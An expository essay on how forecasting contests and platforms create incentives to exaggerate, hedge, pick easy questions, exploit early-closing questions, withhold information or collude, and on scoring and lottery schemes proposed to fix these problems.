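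A contestant who wants the prize cares about her probability of coming first, and a better expected score doesn't always raise it. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a single event has a 50% chance of happening. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is exactly right, but she can't win, because Bob has the best score if the event happens and Charlie has the best score if it doesn't. If she says 0% or 100% instead, she wins half the time.

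### One question, two contestants

Bob and Charlie's reports are fixed in that example. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when every contestant is strategic. Its simplest case has one question and two contestants. The chance of rain is either 40% or 60%, with equal probability. One contestant, the informed forecaster, knows which it is. Her rival doesn't and so believes the chance is 50%. The better score wins, and a coin toss decides ties.

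Suppose the informed forecaster believes 40% and her rival says 0% or 100% at random. If she honestly says 40%, she wins exactly when he guesses wrong, which is half of the time. The same is true of any other report strictly between 0% and 100%. If she says 0%, there are two cases. Half of the time he also says 0%, and she wins the coin toss with probability 1/2. Otherwise he says 100%, and she wins if it stays dry, which has a probability of 60%. Her chance of winning is therefore

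½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.55.

Her rival can't do better than guessing either. He wins 45% of the contests by guessing, while any report between the extremes would win only when she is wrong, 40% of the time. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. The evaluator receives a forecast of 0% from someone who believes the probability is 40%, and a random number from her rival.

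The incentive to exaggerate grows with the number of contestants. Against nine rivals who all guess 0% or 100%, a forecaster who honestly reports 40% wins only if all nine are wrong, which happens about 0.2% of the time. Reporting 0% instead would win 12% of the time.

With two questions, the equilibrium is more complicated, but the informed forecaster still never reports her belief. If she believes 40% on both, she reports 50% on both with probability 3/8, and otherwise reports 0% on one and 50% on the other. Her rival usually reports 50% on both and sometimes moves each report to 25% or 75%. Against this rival, her equilibrium reports win 56% of the time, while honest reports of 40% would win only 44%. Two honest reports beat two reports of 50% only if neither event happens, and the probability of that is 36%.

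### Why contestants exaggerate

Real forecasters may care about their scores as well as their rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model two forecasters who each receive a proper score for a single event and a bonus for beating the other. They find that a forecaster who values the bonus should typically extremise, meaning she should report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one she believes.

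A simplified version shows why. Suppose the forecaster believes *p*, reports *r*, and thinks her rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the weather. If it rains, she wins when his report is below hers, which has probability *r*. If it stays dry, she wins with probability 1 − *r*. Her overall chance of winning is

*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*),

which is one minus her expected absolute error. The contest ranks people by a proper score, but it gives her the incentives of absolute error, under which the best report is always 0% or 100%.

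If she also cares about her Brier score, and the bonus is worth *b* on the same scale, her best report is *p* + *b*(*p* − ½), or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. With *b* = 0.5, she reports a belief of 70% as 80%, a belief of 30% as 20%, and every belief above about 83% as 100%.

Lichtendahl and Winkler note that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. In the example, only 70% of the events she gives an 80% chance will happen. A client who knows how she exaggerates can correct for this only partly, because she says 100% whether she believes 85% or 99%.

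Extremising worsens a contestant's expected score, but it also makes the score more variable, which helps if she is behind. Suppose one question is left, her total Brier loss is 0.2 higher than the leader's, and both believe the event has a 50% chance. If both report 50%, she is certain to lose. If the leader reports 50% and she reports more than about 78%, she wins if the event happens. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a losing sports team that starts attempting long shots.

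### Why a leader hedges

A contestant who is far ahead has the opposite incentive, because she wants less variance. Suppose the informed forecaster knows each day whether the chance of rain is 40% or 60%, and the contest lasts 100 days. Her only rival says 50% every day, so his total loss is 25 whatever the weather. If she is honest, her loss is 0.36 on days when the less likely weather occurs and 0.16 on the others. She beats him if the less likely weather occurs on fewer than 45 days. The expected number of such days is 40, and she wins about 84% of the time.

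She can do better by hedging, which here means moving her reports towards his.

| Her reports | Expected lead | Standard deviation of lead | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% (honest) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 84% |
| 45% and 55% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 94% |
| 49% and 51% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 97% |

Hedging makes the forecaster's expected lead smaller, but it reduces the variation in that lead by more. In a contest, she only has to finish ahead.

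Monroe and colleagues prove that this incentive doesn't disappear as the number of questions increases. If one forecaster is sufficiently better informed than her rivals and everyone reports roughly honestly, she does better by moving every report halfway towards 50%. For example, when the true probabilities are 10% or 90% and there are at least 32 questions, she gains by saying 30% or 70%. Roughly honest reporting therefore can't be an equilibrium, however long the contest is.

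The theorem shows that she gains by hedging, but the gain may be tiny. If the contest with the 40% and 60% days lasted 1,000 days instead of 100, an honest forecaster would lose to the same rival less than once in 1,000 contests. Moving her forecasts halfway towards his would cut her chance of losing to roughly one in a million. If she cared even slightly about the score itself, that could outweigh the difference. Nobody has worked out the equilibrium for more than a few questions, so it is unclear how a rival who expected her to hedge would respond.

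### Is honesty best in the long run?

Aldous (2019) notes in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that a player who only wants to win shouldn't report truthfully. Many organisers still assume that contestants will be honest if there are enough questions. Monroe and colleagues call this assumption folklore and quote an earlier remark from Aldous's paper, that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". That remark is about expected scores, for which it is correct.

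His own result concerns luck in contests where nobody is strategic. He simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. When only two contestants compete, someone who is typically off by 10 points beats someone who is off by 15 in 78% of tournaments. But with all 300 contestants, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestant never won.

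This happens because the best forecasters make nearly the same predictions and get nearly the same scores, while the scores of less accurate forecasters vary more, with some better and some worse. If every question is a fair coin toss, someone who always says 50% has a total loss of 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected loss of 26, but about a 15% chance of beating 25. Among hundreds of such contestants, a few will be lucky enough to beat the perfect forecaster easily. An expert who wants to win therefore has to take risks too, even though she knows more than everyone else.

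When Aldous made the whole field less accurate, the better forecasters again became more likely to win. He also assumed that contestants make independent errors, but people who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction. Shared errors would leave fewer contestants scattered around the truth, and so fewer lucky winners. The superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions in later years, which would be surprising if luck alone had put them at the top.

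Monroe and colleagues also identify conditions under which two contestants will be roughly honest. Each must be quite unsure how their scores will compare, and each must think her chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%, whatever she reports. Her chance of winning then rises almost linearly with her score on any single question, so maximising one nearly maximises the other. When one contestant is far ahead, the relationship is no longer close to linear, and a contestant can gain by changing the variance of her score.

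Under these conditions, the largest misreport shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes sixteen times as many questions. But adding questions can also break the conditions, because if one contestant is even slightly better, she is almost certain to win a long enough contest, and the two are no longer evenly matched. With three or more strong contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, which again encourages exaggeration. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect the top group in a real contest to extremise, and suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard so that they don't know who is far ahead or behind.

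### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner, no scoring rule can make honesty strictly better than every misreport. A contestant has infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many possible patterns of winning and losing, so some different reports must win and lose in the same cases. A contest that makes honesty strictly best must therefore choose its winner partly by chance.

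The obvious lottery gives each contestant a chance proportional to her score, but this fails because she can also influence the total by which the organiser divides the scores. Witkowski and colleagues avoid this by using an idea from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who pay each forecaster the difference between her score and the average score of the others. For one event with *n* contestants, the event lottery gives each of them a

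chance of winning = 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (average Brier loss of the others − own Brier loss).

The contestants' chances of winning are never negative and always add up to one. A contestant can't affect the other contestants' losses, so she maximises her chance of winning by minimising her own expected loss, which means reporting her belief. It doesn't matter whether she likes risk, since she can only win or lose.

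Here are the chances for Alice, Bob and Charlie.

| Contestant | Report | Chance if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 50% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Bob | 90% | 50.7% | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| Charlie | 10% | 10.7% | 50.7% | 30.7% |

Alice couldn't win the ordinary contest with an honest report, but now she has the best chance. If she said 100%, her overall chance would fall to 30.3%.

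In a contest with many events, the organiser can pick one at random and hold this lottery for it. Honesty is then optimal even if the events are correlated. But nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 contestants wins at most 2% of the time, regardless of the number of events.

Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, in which the organiser holds a separate lottery for every event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the probability that the best forecaster wins approaches one. However, contestants have an incentive to report truthfully only if they regard the events as independent, because one more lottery win matters only when the contest is close. If the contest tends to be close when the weather is wet, a contestant will report the chance of rain given a close contest instead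 of the overall chance of rain.

The lotteries need many questions to pick out the best forecaster reliably. Suppose one contestant is certain and right about all 100 questions, and her 99 rivals are certain and wrong about all of them. She has only a 2% chance of winning each question's lottery, so she expects to win two. Each rival expects to win about one, but about eight of them will win three or more by luck.

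### Making better scores count for more

Frongillo and colleagues get better selection in large contests by giving up exact truthfulness. They use a method from machine learning called multiplicative weights. The organiser adds up each contestant's Brier loss *L* over all the questions, then draws a single winner with chances proportional to

*e*^(−η*L*).

The number η controls how strongly the draw favours good scores. If η is very large, the best score almost always wins, as in an ordinary contest. If η is small, one question can change a contestant's chances only slightly, and the curve is almost straight over that range. Her best report therefore nearly maximises her expected score, as with the two evenly matched contestants. Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report more than 4η from her belief gives her a lower chance of winning than some other report, whatever her rivals do.

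With η = 0.0025, for example, nobody has a reason to misreport by more than one percentage point, but the draw is quite random. If one of two contestants has an average loss of 0.15 and the other 0.20, the better one wins 56% of the time after 2,000 questions and 78% after 10,000.

Frongillo and colleagues also calculate how many independent events are enough for the winner to be nearly as accurate as the best contestant. "Nearly" means that the winner's mean squared distance from the true probabilities is at most ε higher, and this must hold with probability 1 − δ. With *n* contestants, the numbers are

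- 2 ln(*n*/δ)/ε² for an ordinary contest, if everyone is honest
- 5(*n* − 1) ln(4(*n* − 1)/δ)/ε² for separate event lotteries
- 200 ln(2*n*/δ)/ε² for multiplicative weights.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives the following approximate numbers of events.

| Contestants | Ordinary contest, if everyone is honest | Event lotteries | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
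| 100 | 1,500 | 440,000 | 170,000 |
| 442 | 1,800 | 2,300,000 | 200,000 |

The last row matches the size of a 2017 Kaggle contest, which had the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. The number of events grows roughly in proportion to the number of contestants for event lotteries, but only logarithmically for multiplicative weights. With fewer than about 40 contestants, however, the number guaranteed to be enough is smaller for event lotteries. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a real contest might need fewer events. But ε = 0.1 is a loose tolerance. If the best contestant is perfect, it allows a winner who is typically off by 32 percentage points. Reducing ε to 0.01 requires a hundred times as many events.

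An organiser who only wants to find the best forecaster may not need a lottery. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, in some equilibrium, an ordinary contest still picks her with high probability after a number of events that grows only logarithmically with the number of contestants. If they are right, the main reason to change the contest is to get forecasts that people can use.

### When events are correlated

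The guarantees above assume independent events, but some events are correlated. For example, elections in neighbouring districts tend to go the same way. In the extreme case where all events have the same outcome, a thousand questions provide no more information than one, and no contest can reliably find the best forecaster.

*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives a less obvious case. Suppose one coin toss decides whether all the events in a contest have a probability of 25% or all have a probability of 75%. Before the contest, the correct forecast for each event is 50%. But if one rival always forecasts 25% and another always forecasts 75%, a contestant who forecasts 50% will almost certainly lose to one of them.

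They show that multiplicative weights still works if the correlation is mostly local. Each event may depend strongly on a group of at most *b* events, including itself, but outcomes outside that group may change its probability only slightly. The number of events needed grows with *b*². With 100 contestants, groups of ten and the same ε and δ as before, the guarantee requires about 39 million events, and outcomes outside the group may shift an event's probability by no more than half a percentage point. Frongillo and colleagues suggest treating each US state as a group of local elections, but a national swing between the parties could easily shift probabilities by more than that.

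### Reputation instead of a prize

Many professional forecasters never enter a contest but still want clients to think they are talented. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *The strategy of professional forecasting* that this desire can push forecasts in the opposite direction from a prize.

Suppose everyone initially expects the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster's private information points to 4%. If she trusts both equally, her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who expect her to be honest will infer from a 3% forecast that her information pointed to 4%. They will later compare this 4% with actual growth to judge how good her information was. But she expects growth of 3%, so she would like them to think her information pointed to 3%. To give this impression, she forecasts 2.5%, which is closer to what everyone already believed.

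Clients who understand this will stop taking her forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that in equilibrium her forecasts are no longer biased towards the common view, but her wish to look well informed makes them less precise than honest ones.

In a winner-take-all contest with many forecasters, she would instead forecast more than 3%. A forecast of 3% is most likely to be right, but fewer rivals will have predicted unusually high growth. She therefore accepts a lower chance of being right in return for less competition, and puts more weight on her private information than an honest forecaster would.

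This exaggeration can even help a client who simply averages the forecasts. If growth is really 4% and many forecasters have independent information centred on 4%, their honest forecasts will average only 3%, because each gives half the weight to the initial 2%. Exaggerated forecasts can average closer to 4%. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result of this kind by Lichtendahl and others, but add that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averages and can use honest reports to advantage.

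*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, supports part of the theory of reputation. People who wanted to seem well informed were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. This makes sense because someone whose information contradicts a strong common expectation will often think the expectation is still more likely to be right.

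### Playing for rank in practice

The two theories predict different forecasting errors. If forecasters exaggerate to stand out, their high forecasts will tend to be too high and their low forecasts too low. If they move their forecasts towards the common view and clients take those forecasts at face value, the pattern reverses. Honest forecasts show neither pattern. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, studies of professional forecasters by Zitzewitz (2001) and Bernhardt and others (2006) found strong signs of exaggeration, as the contest theory predicts. This evidence is indirect, because honest forecasters who trust their own information too much would produce the same pattern. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) later combined reputation, contests and bias in a single model that researchers can fit to such data.

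The 2017 Kaggle contest provides more direct evidence. Contestants submitted statistical models that gave probabilities for every possible pairing in a US college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle afterwards that he had built one model of the games and another of "what the competitors are likely to submit". He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five, which earned prizes. His account shows that a winning forecast need not be the winner's honest one, though it doesn't show how common this strategy is. Witkowski and colleagues point out that predicting other contestants also takes time away from predicting the games.

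## How can forecasters gain by choosing questions, timing reports or colluding?

A forecaster can often improve her record without learning anything new, even when there is no prize for coming first. Propriety applies to a single report on a single question. Forecasting platforms, where people predict elections, wars and economic figures, combine scores from many reports on many questions, and a forecaster can influence which scores are included and how much each one counts.

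### Answering the easy questions

If a platform ranks people by their average Brier score and lets them choose their questions, a forecaster can improve her average by skipping highly uncertain events, such as coin tosses. Even if she knows the exact probabilities, she expects to lose 0.25 on a coin toss but only 0.0475 on an event that is 95% likely.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work out which questions a forecaster should skip to protect her average score. If her average loss is 0.16, she should skip every event with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the probability exactly, because her expected loss, *p*(1 − *p*), is above 0.16 throughout that range. Any report between 40% and 60% is certain to worsen her average, since even the better outcome gives her a loss above 0.4² = 0.16. Clients often most want help with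 these uncertain questions.

One fix is a relative score, which subtracts the crowd's loss on the same question from her own. This removes the question's difficulty from the comparison, but she may still have a reason to skip questions. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and she knows that it won't happen. If she says 0%, she beats the crowd by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average, so a perfect answer to this question would worsen their average.

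Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them solves this problem, because every question on which she expects to beat the crowd now improves her total. But it can reward people who know nothing. Suppose two other forecasters say 20% and 80%, and the platform subtracts the average of their losses. That average is (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34 whether or not the event happens. Someone who enters the midpoint, 50%, loses 0.25 and beats that average by 0.09 either way. Sempere and Lawsen show that copying the average forecast always works when the others disagree, because squared error is convex. They add that the copies make the crowd's forecast slow to respond to news, since the platform averages new reports with many old ones that nobody updates.

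A platform can also enter the crowd's forecast for any question a forecaster skips, then average her score over all questions. Since she gets the crowd's score on the questions she skips, she gains by answering whenever she knows better than the crowd, and gains nothing by copying it. However, this doesn't reward the people who forecast first and give the crowd something to follow, and someone who never does any work gets the crowd's score. Requiring everyone to answer every question would also prevent selection, but few volunteers have the time.

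### Questions that close early

Most platforms let a forecaster revise her report while a question is open, and they average her score over time. The averaging needs care when a question closes as soon as the event happens, as in "Will the prime minister leave office this year?" According to Sempere and Lawsen, Good Judgment Open and other sites on the same software averaged in 2021 over the time the question had actually been open.

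In one of their examples, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. The forecaster reports *r* for the first two weeks and 0% after that. If the event happens, those two weeks are her whole record, and her loss is (1 − *r*)². If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of her record, and her loss is (2/52)*r*². Her expected loss is therefore

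0.1 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *r*²,

which is lowest at *r* = 74%. Her report for the first two weeks counts 26 times as much if the event happens as it does otherwise. The honest odds of 1 to 9 therefore turn into 26 to 9, which is a probability of 74%.

| Report in the first two weeks | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss | Expected loss when averaged over the full year |
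|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 0.81 | 0.0004 | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 74% | 0.07 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and can't happen later, the best report for that day is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but that doesn't follow from their formula.)

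The last column shows the fix, which is to divide by the question's scheduled length even if the question closes early. The weight of each day then no longer depends on the outcome, so honest reporting is again the best strategy.

It is hard to tell how much the flaw affected real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen point to a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's forecast started too high. They don't think anyone did this deliberately, and we can't rule out an ordinary mistake from a single question.

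The company behind the site told Sempere and Lawsen it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the original forecasting tournament, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, but other participants voted not to change the score. The Good Judgment Project won that tournament partly by pushing its average forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and the flawed score may have made this look more useful than it was. For instance, if an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question's term and can't happen later, reporting 75% at the start gives an expected loss of 0.150, against 0.168 for an honest report. Sempere and Lawsen think the effect was small, because the project won by a much larger margin than such gains could explain.

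Correct weights don't help if a forecaster is impatient. One highly ranked forecaster on the platform CSET-Foretell commented that he would get many points if the US government soon sued Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law. The question could resolve negatively only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score. If he ignores that outcome completely, his best report is 100%, whatever he believes.

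### Keeping information back

A relative score also discourages forecasters from sharing information. Suppose a forecaster learns that an event has a 90% chance while everyone else says 50%. If she keeps this to herself, her expected loss is 0.09 and theirs is 0.25, so she expects to lead by 0.16. If she explains her reasons and they all move to 90%, her lead disappears, although the crowd's forecast is now much better. A proper scoring rule doesn't remove this incentive to withhold information, because she reports her true belief in both cases.

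In 2021, nine of the top ten forecasters on the platform Metaculus had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with prize money, because he realized that "it's better for me not to share". The low rates could also mean that writing comments is tedious.

Some people have gone further and spread false information. In July 2017, an outfit called Delphi Analytica published a dubious poll that showed the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63, then recovered to 70. Anyone who knew the poll was coming could have profited from the drop, though the political scientist who investigated the poll thought trolling was the more likely motive.

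Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying groups for their joint accuracy, or paying each forecaster partly for her own score and partly for the accuracy of the crowd's forecast. The second idea encourages sharing but can distort reports. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 70%, her only colleague will report 30%, and both parts of her pay have equal weight. If the crowd's forecast is the average of their two reports, her best report is 78%, because going above 70% moves the average closer to what she believes. The organiser must also pay for the scores directly instead of dividing a fixed prize, or helping others would again cost her money. The organiser therefore can't know the total cost in advance.

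### How two platforms score now

According to its *Scores FAQ* as of August 2026, Metaculus avoids the early-closing problem by averaging log scores from a question's opening to its scheduled close, with a score of zero for any time after an early resolution. Without those zeros, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Forecasters sometimes complain, however, that they got few points for correctly predicting an event that happened early.

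Metaculus's Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. These scores add up to zero on each question, so forecasters still have an incentive to withhold information. They also still have an incentive to copy the Community Prediction, the platform's combined forecast, because it usually has a positive Peer score. In many tournaments, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for an initial period, but forecasters can copy it once that period ends.

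In tournaments, Metaculus adds up each contestant's Peer scores and counts unanswered questions as zero, so skipping a question on which she expects a positive score lowers her expected total. It then divides the prize money in proportion to the squares of the totals, with nothing for a negative total. Metaculus calls this "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. With only a few, squaring the totals rewards risk. A contestant who is certain of 100 points gets 10,000 shares of the prize money, while one who is equally likely to finish with 50 or 150 gets 12,500 on average. The incentive to take risks is weak when one question can change the total only slightly.

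Selection is still a problem in rankings that use averages. When Metaculus first tried ranking people by their average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had answered between 30 and 40. It then added imaginary questions with a score of zero to bring everyone up to 40. This lowers a lucky forecaster's average of +60 over five questions to +7.5, behind someone who averages +20 over 40 questions. The current version, described in Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, weights each question by how long the forecaster had an active prediction, and makes an adjustment if these times add up to fewer than 30 full questions. But someone who averages +20 still gains by skipping a question on which she expects +5. Metaculus acknowledged this disincentive when it introduced the averages.

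As of late 2025, Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* still names the Relative Brier Score as the site's main measure, and its leaderboards rank people by how much more accurate they are than the crowd. So forecasters there still have a reason to keep information to themselves. Whether they can still exploit early closing depends on whether the site now averages scores over the scheduled period.

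An organiser who controls the questions can avoid both selection and timing problems. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus compares forecasting programs with professional forecasters on a shared set of questions, scoring each forecast as it stands at one chosen moment. This method gives forecasters no reason to update afterwards, which is why Metaculus averages scores over time on its main site.

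### Why disagreement is worth money

Two forecasters can also gain by agreeing on what to report. Suppose one believes an event has a 20% chance and the other believes 80%. If both report honestly, one has a Brier loss of 0.04 and the other 0.64, for a total of 0.68 whether or not the event happens. If both report 50%, each loses 0.25, for a total of 0.50.

They need a side payment to share this gain of 0.18. Suppose the first forecaster pays the second 0.30 if the event happens, and the second pays the first 0.30 if it doesn't. Each is then 0.09 better off in either outcome than if both had been honest.

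French noticed in 1985 that this works for the Brier score and many others. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call it arbitrage and prove that every smooth strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event allows it whenever the colluders disagree. The proof uses the convex curve *G* from the first section. A report of *r* scores *G*′(*r*) more if the event happens than if it doesn't, where *G*′ is the slope of the curve. The colluders all report the probability *q* at which the slope equals the average of the slopes at their beliefs. Their joint score then differs between the two outcomes by as much as if they had each reported their own belief, so the gain from colluding is the same in both. The gain is positive because someone who believed *q* would expect each report of *q* to score better than any other report.

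For the Brier score, *q* is the average of the forecasters' beliefs, and for the log score it is the probability whose log odds are the average of their log odds. Under the log score, forecasters who believe 50% and 90% should both report 75%, which raises their joint score by 0.22 whether or not the event happens. The gain grows quickly with disagreement. Under the Brier score, colluders who believe 20% and 80% gain nine times as much as colluders who believe 40% and 60%.

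Paying forecasters relative to each other doesn't prevent collusion. Chun and Shachter show that if each forecaster receives her score minus the group's average, any coalition that leaves someone out can still gain at the expense of those outside it. The Peer score has the same form, apart from a constant factor. Colluders can share prize money even though they can't transfer points between accounts.

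Forecasters can collude without knowing it. A website could collect its users' forecasts, submit the average as each user's report, pay each user what their own forecast would have earned, and keep the difference. It would make a guaranteed profit without knowing anything about the events. One person can also collude alone by opening several accounts. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who uses fake accounts to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered, so that her own forecasts look better in comparison.

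The harm from collusion depends on how the client uses the reports. If he uses the Brier score and cares only about the average forecast, colluders who report their average don't mislead him, although he pays more for it. If he also looks at how far the forecasters disagree, two reports of 50% make the matter look more settled than it is. He also can't learn which forecaster was better.

### Payments that leave nothing to gain

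Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment could rule out arbitrage. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) comes close to doing so by making a coalition's total payment depend only on the sum of its members' reports. Raising the sum increases the total payment if the event happens and reduces it if it doesn't, so no change to the reports can increase the total in both outcomes.

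Their scheme works only if all reports stay at least a fixed distance from 0% and 100%, and the payments can be enormous. With five forecasters and reports between 10% and 90%, Freeman and colleagues estimate that the client might have to pay about 10^13 units. He can scale the payments down, but then forecasters whose reports average close to 50% all receive almost the same amount, whatever they report.

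They also considered weaker forms of propriety. For example, a client can pay a fixed sum to everyone whose report is on the correct side of 50%. Colluders can't profit from this, but a forecaster who believes 51% can say 99% and expect the same payment. Freeman and colleagues improve the scheme by also paying everyone the score of the median report. A forecaster acting alone then never gains by misreporting, and she does worse if the others make certain reports. Honesty is therefore her safest policy, although in many cases a misreport would cost her nothing.

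Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, settled the question by finding payments that are strictly proper and allow no arbitrage, without any limit on the reports. For a yes-or-no event, let each forecaster's error be the distance between her report and the outcome. Apart from constants and a small extra term, her payment is

(sum of the others' errors)² − (her own error)².

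She can't change the first part, so alone she does best by minimising her Brier loss. But when a coalition's payments are added up, the squared errors combine so that only the sum of its members' reports matters. The small extra term covers cases where the outsiders are all certain. Here is what two colluders receive together when a third forecaster says 50%.

| Reports of the two colluders | Joint payment if the event happens | Joint payment if it doesn't |
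|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 60% and 60% | 1.30 | 1.70 |

Forecasters no longer gain anything by moving their reports to the average, and if they change the sum of their reports, they can gain in one outcome only by losing in the other.

The last row also shows that the colluders earn more when their reports are further from the truth, because each profits from the other's error. Suppose both believe the probability is 80%, and the third forecaster still reports 50%. Each colluder expects a payment of 0.57 if both report honestly and 1.05 if both report 0%. Neyman and Roughgarden's scheme therefore rules out a guaranteed profit from collusion but not an expected one. Each colluder would do better still by secretly reporting 80% while the other reports 0%, so the agreement is fragile, but it could last if they can see each other's reports and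 expect to work together again.

Each forecaster's payment also depends mostly on the other forecasters. With 100 forecasters, the first part can be as large as 99² = 9,801, while a forecaster's own accuracy changes her payment by at most 1. This makes the client's costs hard to predict and gives each forecaster a much stronger reason to mislead her colleagues than an ordinary relative score would.

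Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether a strictly proper scheme could also rule out expected gains from collusion. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims that random pairing does this, but colluders can still expect to gain. The client pairs the forecasters at random after they report, and pays each her score minus her partner's. Two colluders paired with each other gain nothing, because their payments add up to zero. But if each is paired with an outsider, they keep the full 0.18 from reporting 50% instead of 20% and 80%. With four forecasters this happens two times out of three, so their expected gain is 0.12, and they never lose. Averaged over all possible pairings, each forecaster receives her score minus the average of the others' scores, a kind of payment that Chun and Shachter had already shown to be open to arbitrage.

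## What if the forecaster cares about, or can change, what happens?

A forecaster may care about what people do with her forecast as well as her score. Suppose an engineer believes that a dam has a 40% chance of needing major repairs, and the owner will hire her for further work if her report reaches 50%. Reporting 50% raises her expected Brier loss by (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01. If a full unit of Brier loss costs her $1,000, the lie costs her $10, so she will lie if the work is worth more than that to her. The owner can't correct for this afterwards, because if the work is worth $10 to her, she will report 50% whether she believes the chance is 41% or 49%.

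An interest that grows steadily with the report has a different effect. Suppose each percentage point she adds to her report earns her $1 from someone else. The first point of exaggeration earns $1 but costs only 10 cents, because the penalty grows with the square of the misreport. Her best report is five points above her belief, since any further exaggeration would cost more than it earns. If the owner pays five times as much for accuracy, the misreport shrinks to one point, but no finite payment removes it entirely. The owner can subtract the exaggeration only if he knows exactly what her outside interest is worth.

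The outside interest can also be profit from another forecast. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, describe work by Dimitrov and Sami on two markets for related events. A trader may misreport in the first market to mislead someone in the second, then profit in the second by correcting the mistake.

### Forecasts that guide a choice

Even a forecaster who cares only about her score can have a reason to mislead a client who uses her forecasts to choose between options. In an example from Chen and Kash, a television network asks an expert how likely each of two shows is to draw ten million viewers. Only one show can air, so the network can check only one forecast.

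Suppose the true chances of success are 60% for show X and 10% for show Y, and the network airs the show with the higher forecast. If the expert is honest, X airs and her expected Brier loss is 0.24. If she says 5% for X and 10% for Y, Y airs and her expected loss is 0.09. The network then airs a show that will probably fail, and because X never airs, nobody will find out that her forecast for it was false.

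Othman and Sandholm studied this problem in 2010. They showed that if the reports fully determine the choice, no score can strictly reward honesty about every option. But for a client who always takes the option with the highest reported chance of success, they found a score that makes the expert honest about the option he takes. If she reported *r* for that option, she receives

2*r* − *r*² if it succeeds, and −*r*² if it fails.

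This is the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus a bonus of 1 for success. An expert who honestly reports a chance of *p* expects to receive *p*², which is 0.36 if X airs and 0.01 if Y airs, so she now wants the network to air the better show. She still has no reason to be accurate about the other show, because saying 30% for Y instead of 10% would change neither which show airs nor her expected payment.

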